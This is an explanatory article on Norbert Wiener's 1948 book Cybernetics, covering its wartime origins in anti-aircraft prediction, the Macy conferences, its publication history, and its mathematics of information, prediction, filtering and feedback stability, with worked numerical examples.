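# Norbert Wiener's Cybernetics (1948): contents, mathematics and public reception

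## What is Cybernetics, and how did it come to be written and published?

*Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* is a 1948 book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It gave a name to the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The book is part history, part mathematics and part speculation about brains and societies. A reader needs advanced mathematics for some chapters and almost none for others.

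*Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) treats aiming a gun, moving a limb and sending a telegram as the same kind of problem. Each depends on messages. Something has to register the current state, transmit that information and act on it, and the power required is secondary. A message is worth sending only if the receiver cannot already predict it, so a theory of messages has to be statistical and cover everything the sender might have sent. Wiener held that such a theory applies to both vacuum tubes and nerves, and he extended it to societies with much less confidence.

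Feedback means using the difference between a desired and an actual result as a new input that corrects the action. When someone reaches for a pencil, the eye and the muscle sense register how far the hand still has to go, and the next part of the movement shortens that distance. A message, in Wiener's usage, is any sequence of measurable events spread out in time, whether it travels by wire, lever or nerve. One example is the changing voltage on a telephone line while somebody speaks. Statisticians already called such a sequence a time series, and hourly temperature readings are a simple example.

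After an introduction on the history of the project come eight chapters:

- I, *Newtonian and Bergsonian Time*: why the motions of the planets would look equally lawful in reverse, while weather and living things have a direction in time.
- II, *Groups and Statistical Mechanics*: the mathematics of averaging over many possible worlds, and its link to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder.
- III, *Time Series, Information, and Communication*: how to measure information, predict a message and separate it from noise.
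- IV, *Feedback and Oscillation*: when feedback steadies a system and when it sets off growing swings.
- V, *Computing Machines and the Nervous System*: the likeness between switching circuits and nerve cells.
- VI, *Gestalt and Universals*: how an eye or a machine might recognise a square at any size or angle.
- VII, *Cybernetics and Psychopathology*: some mental illness as a fault in the brain's handling of messages.
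- VIII, *Information, Language, and Society*: communication as the bond of a society, and the limits of mathematics in studying it.

### The Harvard dinners and the anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener came to this mixture of subjects through an unusual education, which his father Leo, professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, supervised closely. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) recalled taking his first degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in philosophy at eighteen, then studying under Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy at Cambridge before he joined MIT in 1919. Leo also took him to the laboratory of a friend, the physiologist Walter Cannon. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Wiener, Cannon's concept of homeostasis, the body's way of keeping its condition steady, became one of the book's foundations.

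Cannon's collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, ran a monthly discussion of scientific method at Harvard Medical School in the years before the war. The members, mostly young medical scientists, dined at a round table in Vanderbilt Hall. After dinner, someone read a paper and the others criticised it thoroughly. Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a physicist and former student of Wiener's, often brought colleagues from MIT, and Wiener met Rosenblueth at one of these evenings. The two came to believe that the best opportunities in science lay in the neglected areas between established fields. Wiener remarked that if a physiological problem is essentially mathematical, ten physiologists who know no mathematics will get exactly as far as one. They wanted teams in which the mathematician could criticise an experiment and the physiologist could see what a theorem meant for the body.

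*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) recounts that in September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to volunteer. Wiener had also turned to computing machines that summer, and recommended to Bush that the machine be digital and binary, use electronic tubes, run without human intervention and have a fast, erasable memory. The proposal got too low a priority for immediate work. Wiener moved on to anti-aircraft fire, the wartime problem that led to *Cybernetics*.

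Aircraft now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest method, extending the plane's course in a straight line, works well enough until the first shell bursts and the pilot starts to dodge. Calculation wouldn't help much if he could dodge at will, but too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the aircraft, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. Wiener therefore thought the past course of a curved flight might be used to predict its future course well enough to be useful.

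Wiener tried the idea with Samuel Caldwell of MIT on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical calculating machine. The government then took on the project and assigned Julian Bigelow, a young engineer who had worked at IBM, to it. Wiener and Bigelow tested their predictor on a graph of two straight lines meeting at an angle, and found that the settings that best followed a smooth curve made it oscillate violently at the corner. They concluded that no perfect predictor was possible and looked instead for the one with the smallest average squared error, given the statistics of the flights.

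They imitated a dodging pilot by moving a spot of light across the ceiling and having an operator chase it with a second spot. The operator controlled the second spot with a crank, which weights and springs made feel wrong. They used the resulting curves to build an electrical apparatus that could trace the shape of a voltage about half a second before it occurred. Wiener set out the theory in a classified report in February 1942. Monoskop's *Cybernetics*, a page on a reference wiki, gives the print run as 300. The report's yellow binding earned it the nickname "yellow peril".

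No such predictor went into service. In 1948 Wiener explained only that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for curved flight. He was franker in his autobiography, where he wrote that a complete system would have contained many feedback loops, some of them human, whose characteristics nobody had measured. The design was therefore crude, nobody could verify how it would behave, and the performance Wiener could calculate was not impressive. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project "was not a success". That is fair to the gun predictor but not to the theory behind it, which other engineers used to smooth out errors in tracking data.

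### The 1943 paper

The project also forced Wiener and Bigelow to describe the gunner and the pilot in the same terms as the machinery. They thought the gunner and the pilot each watched their own errors and acted to reduce them, much as a servomechanism does (a machine that controls position or motion by feedback, such as a ship's steering engine). Engineers knew that a servomechanism that corrects too strongly or too late swings back and forth ever more widely, a fault they called hunting. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients showed the same fault, and he immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum.

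Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this into a general scheme. They proposed to ignore what an object is made of and to study only its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to its input. Behaviour is purposeful, in their definition, if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They then sorted behaviour by a series of divisions, each of which applies only to the class in the middle column of the row above:

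| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the movement on its way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine steering towards a moving light | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
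| Does the object aim at the goal's future position? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

The order of a prediction depends on how many paths must be foreseen. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it only has to foresee the mouse's path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, since they have to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

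The phrase "may be interpreted" is the definition's weak point, because an observer with enough imagination can read a goal into almost anything. Rosenblueth and his co-authors conceded that the definition was vague, but defended it by pointing to voluntary action. A person chooses to drink a glass of water, and the muscle movements follow. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, then immediately allowed for purposeful behaviour without it. The two statements are consistent only if a single look at the goal beforehand counts as feedback in the first and not in the second.

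The three authors gave a respectable meaning to teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Scientists had rejected it largely because it seemed to put a cause after its effect. If the present error steers the movement, no future cause is needed. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the article "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview that Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* discusses.

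### Princeton and the Macy conferences

The 1943 paper contains no theory of information. In *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, the historian Sugimoto traces how Wiener's plan for the field changed. In 1943 Wiener stressed negative feedback. His exchanges with the mathematician John von Neumann during 1944 turned him towards control mechanisms, and at a meeting in 1945 he proposed communication as the subject that joined control engineering to computing.

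Von Neumann and Wiener called a meeting at Princeton. Herman Goldstine, who was working on the ENIAC computer, came with other machine designers. Warren McCulloch of the University of Illinois and Rafael Lorente de Nó of the Rockefeller Institute represented physiology, and the young logician Walter Pitts joined the mathematicians. Each group explained its methods to the others. They found they could share words such as "memory" and "feedback", and Wiener later regarded the meeting as the birthplace of cybernetics. He dated it to the late winter of 1943–44, but Sugimoto's chronology suggests he may have placed it a year too early.

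The larger forum was a series of conferences that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, supported from 1946 to 1953. McCulloch had heard Rosenblueth present the ideas of the 1943 paper at a Macy meeting in 1942, and he chaired the new series, which opened in New York on 8–9 March 1946 under the title "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists 21 core members. Besides the Princeton group, they included Rosenblueth and Bigelow, the anthropologists Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Heinrich Klüver, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop. The first five conferences left no published proceedings, so this record is a reconstruction, much of it from Steve Heims's research for *The Cybernetics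 Group* (1991).

Several parts of the book grew out of these meetings. Klüver told the first one that psychology had no good model of how a brain perceives form, the problem chapter VI addresses. At another, Wiener suggested a scanning device that would compare a figure with a standard figure of a different size, and McCulloch took up the idea in designing a reading machine for the blind. Von Neumann and Lorente de Nó opened the series with talks on digital computers and on nerves, the two subjects of chapter V. The physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain works far more by continuous quantities than by digits.

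The participants disagreed about applying their ideas to society. At the first conference, Wiener and von Neumann had promised that their theories would be useful in economics and political science. But Wiener declined when Bateson and Mead urged him to devote much of his energy to social questions. He wrote in the book that social statistics cover runs that are too short, under conditions that change too much. He named the economist Oskar Morgenstern as the group's adviser on economics, but according to the American Society for Cybernetics, no economist ever attended. Some guests were unimpressed by the whole enterprise, including the geneticist Max Delbrück, who came in the spring of 1948 and remembered that conference as "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

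### The name, the publishers and the misprints

By 1947 the field had adherents but still lacked a name. Wiener first looked for a Greek word for messenger, but *angelos* had already become "angel" in English. He instead derived "cybernetics" from *kubernetes*, the Greek for steersman. The choice honoured James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, the devices that regulate an engine's speed, because "governor" descends from the same Greek word through Latin. It also suited ships' steering engines, which were among the earliest well-developed feedback machines. Wiener learned only afterwards that the physicist Ampère had used a similar word in French, in a sociological sense. The Macy group adopted "cybernetics" as its title in March 1949, after the book was published.

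Wiener received the invitation to write the book in Paris, during a trip to a mathematical conference at Nancy. He dates the trip to 1946 in his autobiography, but to the spring of 1947 in the book's introduction, which he wrote within months of the trip. A colleague from MIT introduced him to a Mexican named Freymann, who ran the scientific publisher Hermann et Cie from a drab little bookshop opposite the Sorbonne. Freymann asked for a booklet on communication, the automatic factory and the nervous system, and they agreed to the contract over a cup of cocoa. Wiener, who also needed the money, wrote the book in Mexico, where he had gone to do experiments with Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth seldom started work before mid-afternoon, so Wiener, who worked poorly after dark, had long mornings for the book.

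When Wiener showed the manuscript at MIT, the Technology Press, the institute's own publisher, wanted an American edition, but Hermann already held the rights. Wiener writes only that there were legal and moral considerations to settle and that the parties settled them. Monoskop repeats a harsher version from the French writer Pierre de Latil, in which MIT had Wiener under contract and did its best to stop the French publication until Freymann found a compromise. The same entry describes Wiener and Freymann as old friends who had lived together in Mexico, which conflicts with Wiener's story of an introduction in Paris, so it needs some caution. But Wiener dedicated his autobiography to MIT and had reason to be tactful. In a copy of *Cybernetics* described in MIT Libraries' *Year 88*, he thanked John Burchard, a former director of the libraries, for "understanding help" without which "this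 edition would not have been possible". This suggests that there was a real difficulty over rights and that somebody at MIT helped resolve it, but how hard MIT had fought before then is still unclear.

The confusion over who published the book arose because Hermann set the type and printed first, and the American edition, also of 1948, reproduced the French sheets by offset printing. *Time* credited John Wiley alone, as does a bookseller's history, *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing*. The bookseller supposes that Wiley engaged Hermann to supervise the typesetting, but by Wiener's account Freymann commissioned the book and the Americans came in later. *Physics Today* also left out the Technology Press in its review, then apologised in a *Correction* (1949) that gives the Technology Press and Wiley as "jointly responsible". That notice,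 which appeared within a year or so of publication, is the best evidence on the point. The Technology Press became the MIT Press in 1962, according to MIT Libraries' *News from MIT Press* (2022), so accounts that have "MIT Press" negotiating in the 1940s use the later name.

The American edition was printed by offset from the French one, so it reproduced every misprint. Wiener blamed his cataracts, which kept him from reading during the proof stage, and young assistants who did not take the job seriously. According to Monoskop, the proofreaders were Pitts and the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. The errors stayed in print for thirteen years, which matters to readers using the formulas in a first edition.

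For the second edition of 1961, Wiener corrected the misprints and what he called a few errors of content, wrote a new preface, and kept the 1948 text as Part I. The two added chapters show where he thought the original fell short. It had relied mainly on linear feedback, in which the response is proportional to the input, but Wiener now considered real feedback far less simple. It had also barely covered machines that improve with experience. Chapter IX discusses these and machines that reproduce themselves; by then, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that could beat him after ten to twenty hours of learning. Chapter X is about brain waves and how a system might organise itself, and Wiener described it as more a program for further work than a finished piece.

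## How does the book turn messages into mathematics?

The theory behind the anti-aircraft predictor reappears in chapter III in general form. Chapters I and II prepare for it by explaining why a theory of messages has to use probabilities and how an engineer could know those probabilities from a single recording.

### Planets, clouds and the direction of time

Wiener begins with a German children's song about how many stars stand in the sky and how many clouds pass over the world. An astronomer can list the stars, but a meteorologist can't list the clouds because a cloud has no lasting identity. The meteorologist would instead report, for example, that 38% of the sky over Boston is overcast. The two sciences also differ in how they treat time. A film of the planets played backwards still fits Newton's laws, but a reversed film of a thundercloud looks wrong at once, with downdraughts where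 there should be updraughts.

Astronomers know very well the positions and speeds of the solar system's few bodies, which lie far apart in nearly empty space, but the atmosphere consists of an enormous number of similar particles that constantly affect one another. Wiener estimated that simultaneous readings from every weather station on earth would supply less than a billionth of the data needed to determine the atmosphere's state. A forecaster can therefore calculate only a spread of possible atmospheres, and even that becomes less useful the further ahead the forecast goes.

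Newton's laws govern both air and planets, so they can't by themselves explain why weather, unlike planetary motion, has a direction in time. Wiener attributes this direction to the way experimenters work. They fix the starting conditions and observe the range of results. To do the reverse, they would have to collect systems that happened to end up within narrow limits without any interference, and such cases are so rare that he calls them miracles. This explanation assumes that experimenters already have a direction in time, so it explains why we ask questions in only one direction better than it explains why nature has one.

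Wiener applies the point to messages with a thought experiment in which a being whose time runs opposite to ours draws us a square. We would see the remains of the square before the square itself, and they would seem to explain it completely. The drawing would look as accidental as a face seen in a cliff. Wiener concludes that two parties can communicate only if they share a direction of time.

Even the solar system runs down a little, because tides dissipate energy in shallow seas. (Wiener writes that tidal friction speeds up the earth's rotation, but it actually slows it.) The French philosopher Henri Bergson had contrasted the reversible time of physics, in which nothing new happens, with the irreversible time of living things. Wiener argues that modern machines also operate in irreversible time. A designer has to judge a telephone by its average performance over all the conversations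 people are likely to have, so the theory of such machines is statistical, like that of weather. Bergson's argument therefore doesn't rule out that an organism works as this sort of machine does.

### How one record can stand for many

The American physicist Willard Gibbs supplied the statistical method. When nobody fully knew a system's starting state, he studied an ensemble, the collection of all systems that fitted what was known, rather than a single system, and he attached a probability to each part of the collection. The method requires care with infinite sets. If someone fires a bullet the size of a point at a target, the chance of hitting any particular point is zero, yet the bullet hits one of them. Adding up these chances can't give the correct total probability of one.

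Henri Lebesgue solved this problem in Paris at about the same time, while working on trigonometric series and with no interest in physics. His theory of measure extends the idea of length to very complicated sets. Under this theory, the probabilities of separate cases can be added if the cases can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The points of a target cannot all be listed this way, so the rule does not allow adding their probabilities. Probability then behaves consistently, and "probability zero" can describe events that are possible but negligible.

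The ensemble contains every noise that a telephone line might have produced, but in practice an engineer has a recording of only one. Gibbs had hoped to show that the average over a long time in one system equals the average over the ensemble at one moment. He assumed that a system eventually passes through every state open to it, which is false in every case of interest. His followers assumed instead that it comes arbitrarily close to every state. That is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how long the system spends near each state, which affects the average over time.

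Around 1930 Bernard Koopman, John von Neumann and George Birkhoff found the missing result. Wiener relies most on Birkhoff's version. Let T be a rule that moves every member x of the ensemble forward one step without changing the probability of any set, and let f be a quantity with a finite average. The running average of f(x), f(Tx), f(T²x) and so on approaches a limit, except for starting points with a total probability of zero. If every set that T leaves unchanged also has probability 0 or 1, this limit is the same for almost every starting point and equals the ensemble average.

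A box of batteries, each holding its own constant voltage, illustrates why the second condition matters. The statistics of the box never change, but a recording from one battery gives no information about the others. Von Neumann proved that, under very general conditions, such a mixture can be separated into parts that satisfy the condition, so a long record still gives the statistics of the part it came from. Wiener could therefore compute all the averages he needed from the past of a single time series, provided that shifting the whole ensemble in time leaves its probabilities unchanged.

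### What Maxwell's demon has to pay

Chapter II ends with entropy, which Wiener defines as the logarithm of the probability of a state. Particles in a bottle spend most of their time spread almost evenly between its two halves because there are far more even arrangements than lopsided ones. If they start in a lopsided arrangement, their entropy almost always rises.

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary gatekeeper that seems to reverse this. It stands at a gate between two compartments of gas and lets fast particles through in one direction and slow particles through in the other. One side becomes hot and the other cold, and an engine could run on this temperature difference, which took no work to create.

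Wiener thought it too easy to deny that Maxwell's demon could exist, so he asked what it would need. To sort gas particles, the demon must learn the speed of each approaching particle and where it will strike, and something physical, such as light, must carry that information. In quantum mechanics, observing a particle's position or momentum disturbs its energy by at least a minimum amount, which depends on the frequency of the light. The demon and the gas are therefore coupled, so the law of increasing entropy applies to the two together, and a rise in the demon's entropy can offset a fall in the gas's. Eventually the demon takes on the random motion of its surroundings and can no longer sort particles.

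Maxwell's demon may work for a long time before it stops. Wiener suggested that enzymes might be temporary demons, and that people could be regarded in the same way. His argument was qualitative, and he did not calculate the entropy cost of an observation or how long a demon would last.

### The amount of information

Wiener needed a unit of information to say that Maxwell's demon uses it up. His unit was a single choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as the fall of a coin. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a measurement narrows it to an interval one-eighth as long. The measurement settles three binary digits, so it yields three units of information. In general, narrowing the quantity to an interval of length L yields −log₂ L units, and a perfectly exact measurement would yield infinitely many.

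For a quantity with an uneven probability density f(x), Wiener averages the logarithm and defines the amount of information as

∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

Wiener credits this formula to a personal communication from von Neumann. Its value is large when the density is narrow, so it measures how much somebody already knows about x. The usual entropy has a minus sign in front of the integral and measures how much is still uncertain.

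The amount of information depends on the choice of variable. If x is a length and the unit changes from metres to centimetres, the density becomes a hundred times lower and the amount falls by log₂ 100, or about 6.6, although what is known about the length hasn't changed. Subtracting one amount from another cancels the effect of a change of unit, but Wiener warns that replacing x by x³ generally changes even the difference.

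His main example is a message u mixed with an independent noise v, where both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with an average of zero. Let the message have variance 3 and the noise variance 1, and suppose the receiver observes only their sum, w. The density of u given w is proportional to

exp(−u²/6) × exp(−(w − u)²/2)

Collecting the terms in u gives another Gaussian with mean 0.75w and variance 0.75. The best estimate of the message is therefore three-quarters of the received value, so a reading of 2 gives an estimate of 1.5. The observation reduces the mean square error from 3 to 0.75 and raises the information about u from −2.84 to −1.84, a gain of exactly 1 bit. Wiener's general rule, half the base-2 logarithm of total variance over noise variance, gives the same result, ½ log₂(4/1) = 1.

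Amounts of information from independent sources add up. Processing a message can't increase its information on average, and often reduces it. Squaring a number, for instance, destroys its sign. Wiener presents this as the second law of thermodynamics applied to communication engineering, with lost information corresponding to increased entropy.

### Predicting a series

Most of chapter III concerns messages that unfold in time. Wiener builds them from Brownian motion, the jitter of a particle struck by molecules. Its movements over separate intervals are independent of one another, and their mean square grows in proportion to the length of the interval. A series f(t) is then a weighted sum of all the random shocks up to time t:

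f(t) = ∫ K(s) dξ(t − s), with s running from 0 to ∞

Here dξ is the shock and K(s) is the weight that a shock still carries after a time s. Wiener also gives a version for series that advance in steps, which is easier to follow with numbers. Take a series in which each value is 0.8 times the one before plus a new Gaussian shock e of variance 1:

x(n+1) = 0.8x(n) + e(n+1)

The weights are then 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total variance is 1/(1 − 0.64), or 2.78.

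An engineer who has the record but doesn't know the rule starts with the autocorrelation, the average product of two values a fixed distance apart. One long record is enough to calculate it, by the ergodic theorem. In the example, it is 2.78 at distance zero, 2.22 at one step and 1.78 at two. For a Gaussian series with an average of zero, the autocorrelation determines every other statistic.

A Fourier transform breaks a series down into waves of different frequencies. Applied to the autocorrelation, it gives the spectrum, which is the power at each frequency. The spectrum here is 1/(1.64 − 1.6 cos ω), where ω is the frequency. It falls from 25 for the slowest changes to 0.31 for the fastest, as expected for a series that changes gradually more than abruptly.

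The difficult step is getting from the spectrum back to the weights. The spectrum equals |k(ω)|², where k is the Fourier transform of the weights, so it gives the size of k but not its phase, and different sets of weights can have the same spectrum. A series built in the same way from future shocks instead of past ones would also have the spectrum above. Wiener requires a k for which past shocks determine the past of the series and vice versa. He shows how to calculate the missing phase from the logarithm of the spectrum. In the example, this gives k(ω) = 1/(1 − 0.8e^(−iω)), and the engineer can recover each shock as x(n) − 0.8x(n−1).

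Prediction is then a matter of separating the shocks that have happened from those that haven't. Two steps ahead,

x(n+2) = 0.64x(n) + 0.8e(n+1) + e(n+2)

The first term is known at time n and is the best prediction. The other two are independent of everything in the record, so no method could predict them. Their combined variance, 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, is the mean squared error.

| Steps ahead | Best prediction | Mean square error |
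|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8x(n) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64x(n) | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.512x(n) | 2.05 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | Close to 2.78 |

In continuous time, the error for a lead of A is the integral of K(s)² from 0 to A. An engineer can therefore calculate how accurate the best predictor will be before building it.

### Removing noise, and the rate of transmission

A filter has to recover a message mixed with noise. Suppose the two are unrelated and have power spectra S and N. If the engineer can wait for the entire recording, the best linear filter multiplies each frequency by S/(S + N). Where the message has three times the power of the noise, the factor is 0.75, as in the example with a single number.

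A filter that works as the signal arrives has only the past to go on. Wiener's solution factorises the combined spectrum S + N into |k|² as before. In modern symbols, the filter that best estimates the message at a time a ahead is

H(ω) = (1/k(ω)) × [e^(iωa) S(ω)/k*(ω)]₊

where k* is the complex conjugate of k. The bracket with the plus sign means converting the expression into weights on shocks, deleting the weights on shocks still to come, and converting back. If there is no noise, this reduces to the predictor. If a is negative, the filter reports the message late, and the error never grows as the permitted delay gets longer.

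The same spectra give the rate at which the mixture supplies information about the message. For Gaussian message and noise, in bits per second, it is

R = ∫ log₂(1 + S(f)/N(f)) df, over all positive frequencies f

If a band is 3,000 cycles per second wide and the message has three times the power of the noise, the band carries 3,000 × log₂ 4, or 6,000, bits per second. Wiener compared the integral behind this calculation to the area on a hearing-test chart between the faintest audible sound and the loudest tolerable one, which indicates how much the ear can take in.

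### Where the method stops

The predictor is the best of any kind only if the series is a weighted sum of Brownian shocks. For other series, it is the best linear predictor, meaning the best whose output is a weighted sum of past values. For example, if each value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value, a series that starts between 0 and 1 typically looks random and has no correlation between successive values. A linear predictor can do no better than guess the average, but anyone who knows the rule can predict the next value exactly.

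Wiener knew that most interesting problems, including turbulence, were non-linear. He sketched a way to represent a much wider class of series through Brownian motion, but described it as a programme for the future. In the 1961 preface he pointed to his own 1958 book on the subject, but wrote that much remained to be done.

The theory also assumes that the statistics do not change over time and that the record extends infinitely far into the past. Real records are short, so the autocorrelation is an estimate with errors, and Wiener said only that he and others had begun work on that problem. Series with several variables, such as a daily weather map, require matrices in place of single functions. He and the Soviet mathematician Mark Krein had only partly solved that case. Chapter III closes with quantum mechanics, in which even a system's entire past determines only the probabilities of its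 possible futures.

### Who deserves the credit?

Wiener wrote that the idea of measuring information had occurred at about the same time to R. A. Fisher through work on statistics, to Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories through work on coding, and to himself through work on filters. He added that his definition differed from Fisher's but could replace it in statistical work.

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published on prediction before Wiener did. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) dates Kolmogorov's first paper on extrapolating stationary series to 1939, three years before Wiener's classified report. Wiener cited a 1941 paper by Kolmogorov and acknowledged that it came before his own work, but said he had done much of that work before anyone pointed the paper out to him, and no evidence contradicts this. The 1941 paper's title refers to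 sequences, in which time advances in discrete steps, while Wiener also treated continuous signals, noise and the design of apparatus.

Neither Wiener nor Shannon described any joint work, though they are often said to have collaborated. A sentence in *Cybernetics* may have encouraged the idea, since it refers to a result on transmission rates that "the author and Shannon have already obtained". In an interview with Price (1984), Shannon said that he began to treat information as a matter of probability in 1940, inspired by a 1928 paper by Ralph Hartley, and he dated his first results on coding to 1940–41. Those dates rest on his memory, but a cryptography report he wrote in 1945 already uses both "entropy" and "information theory". He also denied the popular story that von Neumann had given him the word "entropy".

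The Macy conferences began in 1946, a year after Shannon's report. This counts against the claim in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) that Shannon's work originated in Wiener's cybernetics and that nothing like information theory existed before Wiener and the conferences. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a survey, is closer to the evidence in saying that Wiener and von Neumann developed similar ideas "more or less independently of Shannon".

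Shannon owed Wiener something. In 1948, as Monoskop quotes him, he called Wiener's wartime report "the first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem". In an interview with Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, he remembered Wiener as an idol of his student days, from whom he had taken one course. He did not remember him as a big influence on information theory. The earlier statement deserves more weight because Shannon made it at the time and about a particular document. The two statements are compatible if Shannon's debt was for the treatment of continuous signals and not for coding.

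Shannon went further than Wiener on coding. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he began with separate symbols and reached continuous signals by dividing them into ever smaller regions. One of his theorems gives the shortest possible average code length for a source. If a source emits A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the codes 0, 10 and 11 use 1.5 binary digits per letter on average, and no code that can be decoded without error does better. Another theorem is that every noisy channel has a capacity, and suitable codes can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below that capacity, but not above it.

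Wiener's rate formula gives the information that a received signal contains about a message. It doesn't prove that a code exists that could deliver that much information almost without error. Wiener referred readers to Shannon for the general theory of coding. Shannon's proofs left gaps by the standards of pure mathematics, and a reviewer attacked them for this, though Shannon told Liversidge that he had been confident they were rigorous. According to *Kolmogorov's legacy* (2020), Kolmogorov and his students later supplied rigorous proofs in the difficult cases.

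## How does the book compare machines with nerves, perception and mental illness?

Chapter IV opens with two patients in a neurological clinic. The first walks with his eyes on his legs, kicks each one forward, and falls if blindfolded. He has tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis that destroys the part of the spinal cord that receives sensation. His muscles are strong, but his brain gets no signals about where his legs are. The second patient seems healthy until someone offers him a cigarette. His hand swings past it, then past it again on the way back, and he would empty a glass of water before it reached his mouth. He has purpose tremor, caused by an injury to the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Wiener thought the cerebellum normally keeps the muscles' response in proportion to the signals they send back, and that this patient's muscles respond too strongly.

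Machines can fail in both ways. A railway switch may freeze and fail to move, so a device in the tower shows the signalman its actual position. A badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing like the second patient's hand. Wiener called such feedback negative because it opposes what the system is already doing.

### The arithmetic of a feedback loop

In Wiener's basic loop, a motor multiplies its input by A. Part of the output, λ times its size, goes back and is subtracted from the command X, so the motor's actual input is Y = X − λAY. Solving for Y gives X/(1 + λA), and the output is therefore

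AY = X × A/(1 + λA)

With λ = 1 and A = 100, the output is 100/101, or 0.990, of the command. If a heavier load halves A to 50, the output falls only to 50/51, or 0.980, whereas without feedback it would have halved. This is why a ship's steering engine can hold the rudder close to the angle set at the wheel in both calm and rough water.

The calculation leaves out time. Suppose instead that a machine corrects itself in steps, each time by g times the error it measures. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − g:

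| g | Error after each step, starting from 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.06 | Dies out |
| 1.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.06 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.38, 5.06 | Hunts |

Delay can cause hunting even when the correction is the right size. With g = 1 and no delay, the machine removes the error in one step. If it instead acts on the error from one step earlier, the errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeat indefinitely.

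Wiener's stability test deals with continuous motion. An engineer feeds the motor a steady wave and measures how much the motor changes the wave's size and shifts its timing. Together, these measurements give a complex number, which traces a curve on a plane as the frequency y runs from minus to plus infinity. Wiener calls the region to the right of the direction of travel the interior. The loop hunts if the point −1/λ lies in the interior and is stable if the point lies outside, because the formula for the loop becomes infinite when A = −1/λ. If the point is in the interior, this happens for a growing wave, which can then keep itself going without any command.

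For example, a motor with a single lag, A = 1/(1 + z), tolerates any amount of feedback (z stands for iy on the curve), and so does one with two such lags in a row. With three, there is a frequency at which each lag delays the wave by a sixth of a cycle. The total delay is half a cycle, so the correction adds to the error that it should oppose. The three lags also shrink this wave to an eighth of its size, so it grows if λ is above 8. (The text, even as corrected in 1961, gives the limit as 1/8, the reciprocal of the right figure.)

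Engineers had already established this result. Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories had published a stability test of this kind in 1932, and Wiener relied on a 1946 textbook by L. A. MacColl. The test holds only for linear systems, and in an unstable linear system the swings would grow without limit. Jenkins (2011) explains in *Self-oscillation* that non-linear effects determine the size at which real oscillations level off. Wiener likewise noted that a linear theory can't predict the loudness of an organ pipe.

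Wiener also took from MacColl's book the example of a ship steered by gyrocompass. If the error in course sets the speed at which the rudder turns, no amount of this feedback will steady the ship, but adding a second loop that feeds back the rudder's angle will. Wiener argued by analogy that an arm, with its many joints, also needs several loops. He said that "postural" feedbacks support the voluntary feedback by maintaining muscle tone. He attributed purpose tremor to a fault in the voluntary loop, and Parkinson's disease, whose tremor often eases when the patient does something, to a fault in a postural loop.

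### What became of the two patients

Later evidence largely supports Wiener on the first patient. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* describes a man known as IW, who at 19 lost his sense of position and movement from the neck down after a viral infection. His motor nerves were unharmed, yet at first he couldn't control his movements. He relearned to move by watching his limbs and planning every action, and he still has to go to bed when a head cold dulls his thinking. Wiener had allowed for vision as a substitute, but IW also has some control without it. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* tested his wrist movements without visual feedback and reported evidence that he controlled both the position of the wrist and the size of the movement. Planning can therefore provide some of the control that Wiener attributed to feedback.

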